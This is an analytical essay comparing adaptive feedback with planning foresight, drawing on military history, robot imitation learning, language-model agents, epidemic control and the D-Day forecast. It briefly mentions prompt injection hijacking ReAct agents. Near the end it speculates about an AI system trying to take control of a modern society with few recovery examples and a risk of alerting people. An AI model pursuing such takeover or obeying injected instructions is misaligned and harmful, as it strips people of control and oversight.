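The main argument for adaptive command is that the officer on the spot usually knows more than headquarters and knows it sooner. Letting that officer decide removes the delay of sending a report up and waiting for an order. It also gives an army far more responses than one general could dictate, as Ashby's law of requisite variety requires.

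The US Army lists seven principles. Three describe how the method works:

- The commander's intent is a brief statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about.
- Mission orders specify the result and leave out the method.
- Disciplined initiative means departing from the plan when that serves the intent better.

The other four are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a willingness to accept risk. An army has to build most of these through long training before it can safely use the first three.

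They are also hard to achieve in peacetime. General Townsend, who headed the US Army's training and doctrine command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Senior leaders complained that mandatory training had left junior ones few chances to lead.

Commanders who act on their own initiative can also open gaps between their forces. In September 1914 General Alexander von Kluck turned his German army to meet a French attack on its flank near the river Marne. The move was a sensible response, but it opened a gap of about 50 km between his army and the next one. British and French troops marched into the gap, and the Germans retreated.

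American doctrine recommends tighter control when several units must act in close sequence, as in an air assault or an opposed river crossing. It favours looser control in a pursuit, which needs less coordination and offers more chances for initiative.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, tried to explain why quick adaptation wins. He described every combatant as repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of an observation using one's inheritance, culture, experience and latest information. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a posthumous edition of a 1980s briefing, Boyd (2026) calls orienting the most important part of the loop because it shapes what people notice, decide and do.

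Suppose a defender needs twelve hours to collect reports, make a decision and move a reserve. If the attacker does something new once a day, the reserve can arrive while the reports are still accurate, but if the attacker does so every six hours, the reserve arrives two moves late. This is the usual effect of lag in feedback control, except that the enemy chooses when each disturbance comes.

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd claims that defenders whose picture of the battle is repeatedly contradicted by events become unable to form one, and begin to overreact to some threats and underreact to others. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes this as a slide from uncertainty into panic and chaos, but notes that even mild doubt makes decisions slower and worse.

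Boyd offered little evidence for this. To illustrate the effect of tempo, he listed the German attack of 1940, combat between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. The side he considered quicker won all three, and he gave no list of quick armies that lost. The Korean case is also hard to interpret because American pilots were often better trained than their opponents. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) has since expressed the idea in equations in which each side tries to reach its decisions before the other. Such a model can be used to work out what would follow if being ahead matters, but testing whether it does matter requires battlefield data.

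Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* reports that most of the American services used Boyd's four steps only to describe the command process, while the Marine Corps adopted the whole theory. The Dupuy Institute's post *On (Maneuver) War* (2024) describes a visit in 1998 to a Marine college that had a shrine to Boyd, including a mannequin in his flight suit. The post responds to William Owen's article *The Manoeuvre Warfare Fraud*, which accuses maneuver warfare enthusiasts of reading history selectively and comparing their doctrine with a caricature of attrition.

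A different criticism is that speed without judgement only produces mistakes sooner. This is a fair criticism of the slogan that the shorter loop always wins, which INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) calls an oversimplification of Boyd. Boyd himself warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which one side acts fast in the wrong direction and so helps its opponent. According to the post, Boyd would have said the opponent had the quicker loop, because it controlled the pace and shape of events. This answers the criticism but makes the theory harder to test, because if "quicker" doesn't mean faster by the clock, it is easy to decide afterwards that whoever won was quicker.

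### Sedan, May 1940

The German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan is the standard example of adaptive command. General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps reached the river on 12 May 1940, crossed it the next day and was at the English Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

The crossing itself owed a great deal to planning. Guderian's staff had rehearsed it in a war game at Koblenz that spring. He recalled in his memoirs that, short of time, they took the game's orders from the files and reissued them, changing only the dates and moving the start from nine in the morning to four in the afternoon. He had also agreed with the supporting air force commander on a programme of continuous air attack. A superior ordered a single massed strike instead, but the airmen kept to the original programme.

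Initiative mattered more once things went wrong. French artillery destroyed most of the 10th Panzer Division's boats on the eastern side of the attack. Walter Rubarth, an engineer sergeant, got across with about a dozen men and knocked out seven bunkers, which opened a way for others. In the centre, Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck kept his tired regiment moving through the night to take the high ground. Guderian took the biggest risk on 14 May by turning two of his three divisions west before the bridgehead was secure. When his superiors later ordered him to halt, he got round them by getting permission for a "reconnaissance in force".

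The French response fits Boyd's account fairly well. On the evening of 13 May, gunners and infantry fled after hearing a rumour of German tanks, although no German tank had yet crossed the river. Reserves ordered to counterattack that evening did not attack until about half past seven the next morning, by which time German tanks were crossing.

But the defenders were mostly older reservists who had spent much of the winter building fortifications instead of training, and they had just been bombed for hours. They might have broken against a slower enemy too. The Germans were also lucky. On the way to Sedan, more than 41,000 vehicles had jammed the narrow Ardennes roads, and the French did not act on their airmen's reports of the columns in time to bomb them.

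The German plan also relied on a forecast that the best Allied armies would advance into Belgium to meet an attack there. They did, and the French commander had even sent his main mobile reserve towards the Netherlands. At Sedan, the Germans had a rehearsed plan for the river crossing and wide freedom in the pursuit. The battle is therefore good evidence for combining planning with initiative, as American doctrine now recommends, but much weaker evidence that initiative can replace planning.

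### Why Germany still lost

German officers still acted on their own initiative in the Second World War, but Germany lost. When it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its planners expected to destroy the Red Army within weeks and fairly close to the border. Lorries could supply the advance for only about 500 km before it needed working railways, and Soviet track had a different gauge. In August Franz Halder, the chief of the army staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

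Armaments and alliances require much longer foresight than a battle does. A battalion can change direction in an hour, but a country needs years to build aircraft factories or train pilots, so skill in the field cannot correct a wrong strategic estimate in time. Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941, while the invasion of the Soviet Union was failing. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Germany about 40,000.

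Mission command can make such errors worse, because a subordinate who serves the commander's intent skilfully will carry out a bad strategy faster. German officers had little say in the strategy.

### How much better did the Germans fight?

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure how well armies fight apart from their numbers and weapons. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, compares how a battle turned out with how it should have turned out:

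combat effectiveness = actual power ratio / theoretical power ratio.

The theoretical ratio comes from troop numbers, weapons and circumstances such as being on the defensive. The actual ratio comes from ground gained or held, casualties and mission success. At Antietam in 1862, the theoretical ratio of Confederate to Union power was 0.71 and the actual ratio was 1.16, so the Confederates' relative effectiveness was 1.16/0.71 = 1.63.

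By this measure, German units in western Europe and Italy were about 1.2 times as effective as their opponents, and they inflicted about 1.5 times as many casualties per soldier. Dupuy had earlier claimed that the 50% advantage held "under all circumstances", whether the Germans were attacking or defending, winning or losing. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) reprints that claim.

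Careful preparation can outweigh such an advantage. Dupuy calculates that 100 Germans were equivalent to 240 Soviet soldiers in a German armoured corps's attack at Kursk in July 1943, yet the offensive failed. Hitler had delayed it for two months to wait for new tanks, and the Soviets used the time to fortify the area. They then brought in an army group that they had kept in reserve, and the Germans had nothing comparable.

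The estimates have several weaknesses. An earlier version used 78 engagements, 39 of them between American and German divisions. German panzer and panzer grenadier divisions fought in 21 of those 39, although they made up only about a fifth of the German army's panzer, panzer grenadier and infantry divisions in mid-1944. Against American infantry divisions, panzer divisions scored 2.40 and ordinary German infantry divisions scored 1.25.

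The Americans were also the attackers in 36 of the 39 battles, so the result depends heavily on how much Dupuy thought a defender's position helps. He assumed that fortifications made a defender 1.6 times as strong, while some operations researchers use 3.8. Using their figure would cut a fortified defender's score by more than half. The Germans attacked in only three of the battles, which is hardly enough to establish that the advantage held in attack as well.

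Other researchers have found errors in Dupuy's data and mathematics. Anderson (1998), in *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles*, checked the records for Salerno and found that Dupuy's list of the units involved was incorrect. Geldenhuys and Botha, in *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, point out mathematical discrepancies in part of his model. Mansoor, in *The GI Offensive in Europe*, disputes the broader view that the Americans won through sheer material superiority. He argues that equipment would have been useless without trained soldiers, sound doctrine and capable leaders.

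Even a correct score would not measure mission command, because the score is a residual that includes everything the model leaves out. Dupuy attributes the residual at Antietam to Robert E. Lee's generalship and the one at Kursk to the quality of German troops. In the Second World War, the residual could also reflect experience, or the American practice of sending replacements one by one into units already fighting.

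### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

War differs from running a tokamak or building flood defences because, in the US Army's words, "All sides act, react, learn, and adapt." The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly sides can adapt. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the guided artillery shell Excalibur hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

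Drones have gone through similar cycles. Both armies used jammers to cut the radio links of small attack drones. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukraine followed. Troops on both sides then hung nets over roads to catch them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

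The faster an army develops new designs, the more of the time it has one that works. Suppose each design works for six weeks before the enemy counters it, and the army only then starts developing the next. If development takes twelve weeks, the army has a working design for six weeks in every eighteen. Cutting development to six weeks raises that from a third of the time to half. The enemy can cancel the gain by finding countermeasures in three weeks instead of six.

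Both sides in Ukraine adapted quickly, but the front moved slowly. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Russia took about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, or 0.7% of Ukraine's territory. Boyd's mechanism works only when one side is quicker than the other. An army that just keeps up with its enemy gets no such advantage, though it would do much worse if it stopped adapting.

Written doctrine changes far more slowly than weapons do. The US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* describes a March 2025 revision of the service's main operations manual, three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Under the revised manual, units are to protect themselves against constant observation and, where possible, make first contact with sensors or unmanned systems. Stenson's short video *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post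 to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026) presents a further note on changes to the command post.

### Can AI speed up the commander's loop?

Software can already do some staff work much faster than people. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI programs took about ten seconds to produce ten possible plans, while human staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three. The general in charge said not all of the programs' plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that in another round, 97% of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. These results concern plans as written, before an enemy could respond to them.

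Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI will make people more important in war. As AI makes prediction easier, the good data and judgement that prediction depends on become more valuable. By judgement they mean deciding what matters and what a prediction is for. Forecasting the demand for spare parts suits AI because the records are plentiful and the aim is clear. But AI is not suited to deciding whether capturing a hill is worth two hundred lives, because a better forecast of the losses doesn't answer that question.

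Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data and the judgement. An army can fool its opponent's sensors with decoys, or change its habits so that past data mislead. They therefore predict uncertainty and friction within organisations, rather than the rapid robotic wars that others expect.

Part of this argument may not last, because AI systems might learn to recognise deception or a change in enemy habits better than officers do, which is much of what Boyd called orientation. The argument about aims is stronger, because a government has to decide what it is fighting for however capable its software becomes. That argument applies less well to an AI system that pursues its own aims, since it would not need to wait for a human decision.

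*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues more optimistically that AI can condense battlefield information for every level of command while preserving the autonomy of commanders at the front. The same information could also tempt a general to direct every platoon. Moltke had warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and cannot do all of it. AI might remove that limit by letting one headquarters handle thousands of decisions at once, but the headquarters would then depend on communication links that the enemy can jam. Units that understand the purpose of an operation can carry on when those links fail.

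## Do AI agents and robots do better by correcting as they go?

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and then receives the results. Like a general, it can plan every action before it starts or choose each one after seeing the result of the last. Researchers can compare these methods in controlled experiments, which is rarely possible in military history. The experiments show that feedback often helps but can also make errors worse.

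### Planning first or looking after each step

Two projects from 2022 helped make step-by-step observation standard in language-model agents. In ReAct, the model cycles through a line of reasoning, an action and an observation. Inner Monologue applied a similar loop to robots by telling the model in words what was in the scene and whether the last action had succeeded.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) compares ReAct with agents that plan first and then execute. ReAct adapts well in simple, changing tasks but is prone to short-term thinking, and calling the model before every action is slow and expensive. A fixed plan is also harder to hijack, because instructions that an attacker hides in a web page can't easily add steps to it.

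The two designs overlap in practice, because a planning agent can hand each step of its plan to a smaller ReAct agent. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing forces an ordinary ReAct agent to follow the plan it is given. Success doesn't show that the agent followed the plan, since it may have taken an inefficient route, remembered the answer or been lucky. A revised plan may also be no better than the old one, so *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) measures the quality of revised plans separately from task success.

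Robots provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can keep a trained model fixed and change only how often it looks.

### How an imitator's errors compound

Many robots learn by imitation, using a method called behavioural cloning. A person demonstrates a task, and a neural network learns to predict the person's next action from the robot's camera images. Its weakness is that the demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent person gets into.

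Suppose a network learns to steer a car from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. In the situations it has seen, it picks the wrong action with probability ε = 0.001. In the worst case, its first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A mistake at the first of T steps then spoils T steps, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most

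ε·[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε·T(T + 1)/2.

For 100 steps this is about 5, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. For 200 steps it is about 20.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's extra cost can grow in proportion to εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

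1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

If the final policy's error rate is ε in the situations it actually reaches, its extra cost over T steps is at most u·ε·T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When the expert may be unable to recover, as on a cliff road, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

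The car in this example observes the road at every step, so it has plenty of feedback, but it lacks a good response to what it observes.

### Why robots often act without looking

Most robots that learn by imitation now use action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation and the robot carries out part or all of the sequence before observing again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that leading systems run open loop for as long as half a second to a second.

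Robots trained by imitation usually do better when they carry out a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, before looking again than when they look at every step. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested both methods on simulated robot arms. Across 90 tasks, such as opening a drawer, the success rate rose from 68.9% with single steps to 89.2% with chunks. On a harder task called Tool Hang, it rose from 28.0% to 75.2%.

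One explanation comes from control theory. An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even when the machine it controls is stable, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that short open-loop stretches can prevent this.

For example, suppose a robot arm's deviation from its path halves at each step if nobody touches the controls. The demonstrator never strays from the path, so the data don't show how to respond to a deviation, and the network wrongly learns to push the arm further off by 0.6 times the deviation. If the network gets a new observation at every step, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which makes it nearly a hundred times as large after 48 steps.

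Now suppose the network observes the deviation once and plans five actions, wrongly predicting that the deviation will halve at each step. It pushes by 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375 times the original deviation. The arm's stability outweighs these shrinking pushes, and only 22% of the deviation is left after five steps. The network does less harm because it reacts to the deviation less often.

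The proof applies only to machines that are stable without the network's help. Robot arms usually get this stability from a fast, simple controller that drives the arm to whatever position the network commands, so the "open-loop" chunk runs on top of a feedback loop. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, for unstable machines, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can always keep errors from growing exponentially. Their remedy is to disturb the machine during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data include recoveries.

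Lazzati and colleagues found another reason why chunks help. People who demonstrate the drawer task pause for several steps when they reach the handle. A network given only the current image can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end, but a chunk can include the whole pause.

To separate these effects, Lazzati and colleagues tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. On the 90 tasks, the best of these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, more often than the chunked ones. The delay helped because an older observation comes from before the robot's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. In contrast, lag makes it much harder to balance a stick. On Tool Hang, policies with a fixed delay succeeded only 51.6% of the time, but choosing the delay at random at each step raised this to 71.8%. Lazzati and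 colleagues think the errors in predictions from observations of different ages partly cancel, as they do in a panel of forecasters.

Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of chunks to the networks' short memory. When they replaced the demonstrators with programs whose actions depended only on the present situation, robots generally did best by looking again at every step. Robots that learned from demonstrators with hidden intentions also did best that way, once the network had a long enough record of past observations.

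Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even when the demonstrator had no hidden intentions. Zeng and colleagues, who used at least 200 demonstrations per task, suggest that this may be because Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100. Both results could be right, because a network trained on little data has few examples of recovery to learn from. Chunking looks like a workaround for networks with too little memory or experience, so its success is weak evidence against feedback in general.

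### Planning while moving

Large robot models are also slow. The model used in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) takes about a tenth of a second to produce a chunk of actions, but the robot needs a new action every fiftieth of a second. Many systems carry out one chunk and then stop while the model computes the next. If the robot switches chunks without stopping, it may jerk, because the old chunk might go over an obstacle and the new one under it.

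Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still moving. It holds fixed the actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and the model fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly. The model therefore has to predict what will happen during the lag.

Two-armed robots performed six real tasks in 480 trials, which took 28 hours. Real-time chunking got as much done per minute with an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds as with none, while the stop-and-compute method slowed down steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the robot shake so badly that it triggered its safety stop. In simulations with noisy motors, real-time chunking worked better the more often it replanned.

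All three authors worked at Physical Intelligence, the company that built the robot model. Still, the results show that frequent correction can help as long as each correction fits the movement in progress. They also show how much robots rely on second attempts. In most tasks the robot could try again after a mistake, and stopping to compute often led to a final score similar to that of real-time chunking. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in lighting a candle with a match, which allowed no retries.

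### Agents that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent usually reads a transcript of its earlier work before acting again. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how mistakes in that transcript affect later steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

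The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Some of this would happen even at a constant error rate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

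H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

But accuracy per step also fell during a run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward do not explain the decline. They then rewrote the transcripts so that either all the totals were correct or a chosen share were wrong. With correct transcripts, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. They made more new mistakes when the transcript contained more wrong totals, possibly because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

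Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show this effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Simpler remedies had limits. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models, but it works only when the latest turns contain everything needed for the next step. Telling models to recheck earlier work helped some of them at first, but the rechecking then used up the space available for the transcript. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

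In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and large models that answered without written reasoning at most six. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better.

The same problem seems to affect more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures involved something similar. These figures depend on the researchers' reading of each record. In one example, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

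In the adding task, the model got no feedback on whether its total was right. It calculated each total from the previous one, so mistakes carried forward. If a model with 99% accuracy per step detected and corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would stay wrong, and it would have an even chance of completing 693 steps without an uncorrected mistake, instead of 69.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

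ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that tests whether an agent can learn from interaction. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the agent receives no instructions or stated objective. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning, in effect acquiring a world model by playing.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) explains that each completed level earns credit in proportion to

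(human actions / agent's actions)²,

with a cap of 1.15, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Endless trial and error therefore scores badly, and an agent does best if it explores briefly and then plans with what it has learned.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra score was on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and affects what the model sees and remembers. An agent could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by completing fewer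 levels more efficiently.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is similarly strict about comparisons, counting a game with a different description, or without images, as a different environment.

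The 37-point gap suggests that an agent's ability to learn from feedback depends heavily on how it stores what it has seen. This fits Sinha and colleagues' results, although we can't tell from two overall scores which feature of the harness mattered. The games are also turn-based, which makes them easier because nothing changes while the agent thinks.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents mainly on software tasks, where they can run code, read the error messages and try again. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time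 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

That figure is at the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, so longer tasks are needed to tell the strongest models apart. METR also skips some models because its staff time is limited. When it updated the tasks in January, it changed or removed some because an agent could get a good score without doing the work, or because the scoring was faulty, which would lead a self-correcting agent to improve at the wrong thing.

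A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to high reliability. If failures came at a constant rate, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

Long horizons suggest that agents recover from many of their errors. If a 16-hour task took 1,000 actions and any mistake were fatal, the agent would need to get 99.93% of its actions right to have an even chance of success. METR's figures can't show how much of the improvement comes from better correction and how much from making fewer mistakes.

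### Where agents get practice at recovering

Checking its work helps an agent when it gets new evidence from its environment and has learned how to reduce the error. A failed software test provides such evidence within seconds. An agent that reads only its own transcript may add to its mistakes.

Replanning doesn't guarantee that a robot will recover from an error. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robots' actions, then either let the robots continue their planned sequence of actions or had them replan. Neither method consistently shrank the error, and replanning rarely turned a growing error into one that clearly shrank. Goyal concludes that developers should explicitly train robots to recover, because ordinary imitation training doesn't reliably teach them to.

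DAgger needs an expert who knows what to do in every situation the learner gets into, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs one who can recover from disturbances. Such experts exist for driving a car or hanging up a tool. Nobody has comparable experience of taking control of a modern society, so an AI system that tried would have few examples of recovery to learn from, and practising on real people could alert them.

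## When can steering not stand in for foresight?

Even an agent that has learned to recover from its errors needs the chance to do so. Three conditions can take that chance away, and each has a test:

- Irreversibility means that the first serious error ends the game. After the worst mistake that might plausibly happen, could the decision-maker still make another move?
- Long lag means that damage multiplies before anyone sees it. How big will the problem be when a correction takes effect, and could the decision-maker still handle it at that size?
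- A one-shot choice leaves nothing to learn from a first try. Will there be another attempt, or can cheaper trials teach the same lesson beforehand?

A decision that fails one of these tests needs foresight, though not always about the distant future.

### Errors that end the game

A forager who tastes unfamiliar mushrooms gets feedback from every one. He can spit out a bitter one and avoid it next time, but the symptoms of a death cap usually begin at least six hours after the meal, too late to undo the mistake. If one species in fifty were deadly, a forager who tried a new one every week would have about a 35% chance of surviving the year, and what he learned from earlier species would not protect him from the next.

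People can eat wild mushrooms safely because field guides record which ones killed other foragers. Trial and error works for the population even though some of its members die. It would not work if one mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

### An epidemic with a two-week lag

In *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021), Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments restricted contact. The effect of restrictions typically took at least nine days to appear in the figures, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. In Britain, daily confirmed cases grew about eightfold in the nine days after 13 March 2020, when the government first asked people with symptoms to stay at home.

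A government that watches hospitals may have to wait longer. van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, use a delay of 14 days between infections and their appearance in hospital data. In that time, an epidemic that doubles every three days grows by a factor of

2^(14/3) ≈ 25.

A hundred infections become about 2,500 before the government can respond to the original hundred. If it then takes three days to act, they become about 5,000. If hospitals can cope with ten times the present number of patients, the lag can be at most about ten days, by the same reasoning as the lag bound for the pinball table. Doubling the number of beds extends that limit by three days.

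The government also needs to know the growth rate. Much of the early literature gave a doubling time of five to seven days, which implies four- to sevenfold growth in two weeks. A government that relied on those estimates would have prepared for less than a third of the cases it got. Pellis and colleagues complain that public discussion concentrated on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, which doesn't measure how quickly those infections happen. A reproduction number of 2.2 is compatible with a doubling time of 7.4 or 3.5 days, depending on how soon people pass on the infection.

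Van Heusden and colleagues show that feedback can work despite a long lag if the correction begins early. They simulated 400 epidemics with widely varying reproduction numbers and with delays of 4 to 28 days. With a fixed policy, 40% of the epidemics passed 13,500 simultaneous infections. A simple rule that adjusted restrictions every two weeks kept all of them below 550 once it had been running for two months. But the rule's target was about 270 infections, so it was correcting small deviations. The researchers also assumed that strict enough measures could always stop the spread.

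In another of their simulations, acting early also led to fewer infections for the same average level of restrictions. A government that relaxed restrictions first and tightened them later had 2.7 times as many infections as one that did the reverse. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced infections in a simulated outbreak by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions.

### Forgetting the beer on order

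People often handle lags badly even when they know about them. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports on a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain, except the brewery, which makes its own. Deliveries take at least three weeks. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week.

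The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman simulated with the same limited information. The best possible strategy was too complicated to calculate and may have cost even less than the rule. Although customers never bought more than eight cases a week, the breweries' orders rose to an average peak of 32. Players ran out of beer, ordered far too much and then paid to store the excess.

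The main cause was that players counted only about a third of the beer already on order. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and orders two-thirds of the shortage, or eight cases, every week. If nothing arrives for three weeks, she has 24 cases on the way to fill a gap of 12. One brewery manager who ignored the beer on order raised his orders to 50 cases and ended up with 69 in stock. Another, who counted all of it, placed orders that varied less than the ones he received.

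The players lacked full information, because only the retailer saw what customers bought and the rules said the players could not confer. But Sterman had found the same errors in an earlier experiment, in which one person managed a simulated economy with perfect information and no time limit. He had to discard most of his beer games because of bookkeeping errors, and those games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the published result probably understates the problem.

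Afterwards, most players guessed that customer demand had risen and then collapsed, and many said they needed better forecasts. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop players from buying too much if they ignore the beer that is still on order. These players did not grasp the effects their earlier decisions were about to have. A program can easily track those effects, so an AI system could manage lags much better than people do, though it could not shorten the delivery time.

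### One forecast for Normandy

The Allies could not attempt the Normandy landings, learn from a failure and try again the next day. The Met Office's *A synoptic chart for 6 June 1944* puts the force at 160,000 troops, more than 5,000 ships and 13,000 aircraft. A failed landing would have killed many of those men and shown the Germans where the Allies meant to attack.

Lawrence Hogben, one of the six forecasters, recalled that the tides and the moon left only four possible dates: 5, 6, 19 and 20 June. He and his colleagues used past weather records to put the odds against suitable weather on any one of those dates at 13 to 1.

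The forecasters could at least practise during May. Their five-day forecasts were terrible, but the 18 two-day forecasts they gave General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, proved largely correct, so he knew roughly how far ahead he could trust them. He had planned to land on 5 June but postponed the invasion two hours before the main force was due to sail, because the forecasters expected strong winds and low cloud. The American team had at first wanted to go ahead, which would have led to disaster, according to Fleming's *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*.

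Early on 5 June, Eisenhower ordered the landing for the next day. James Stagg, who presented the forecasts to him, called the decision "final and irrevocable" in his diary, quoted in the Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord*. Eisenhower had been steering until then, but after that he depended on a forecast for the next day or so.

The D-Day forecast was good enough, but the forecasters may not have understood the weather. Persson re-examined the records in *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, and the American Meteorological Society summarises his conclusion as more luck than skill. The forecasters expected a ridge of high pressure that never arrived. Instead, a lingering depression happened to raise the clouds, though the wind stayed strong enough to make many of the troops seasick.

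The same team could have failed badly on the next possible date. According to Hogben, on 17 June the forecasters unanimously predicted calm weather for the 19th and would have advised that the invasion go ahead. Instead, a gale destroyed one of the two artificial harbours the Allies had built off the beaches. The practice in May had taught the forecasters to ignore their five-day forecasts, but the weather then was settled, so the practice was a poor guide to the storms of June.

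### Technologies that harden with age

A new technology may become harder to correct while society is still learning what needs correcting. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

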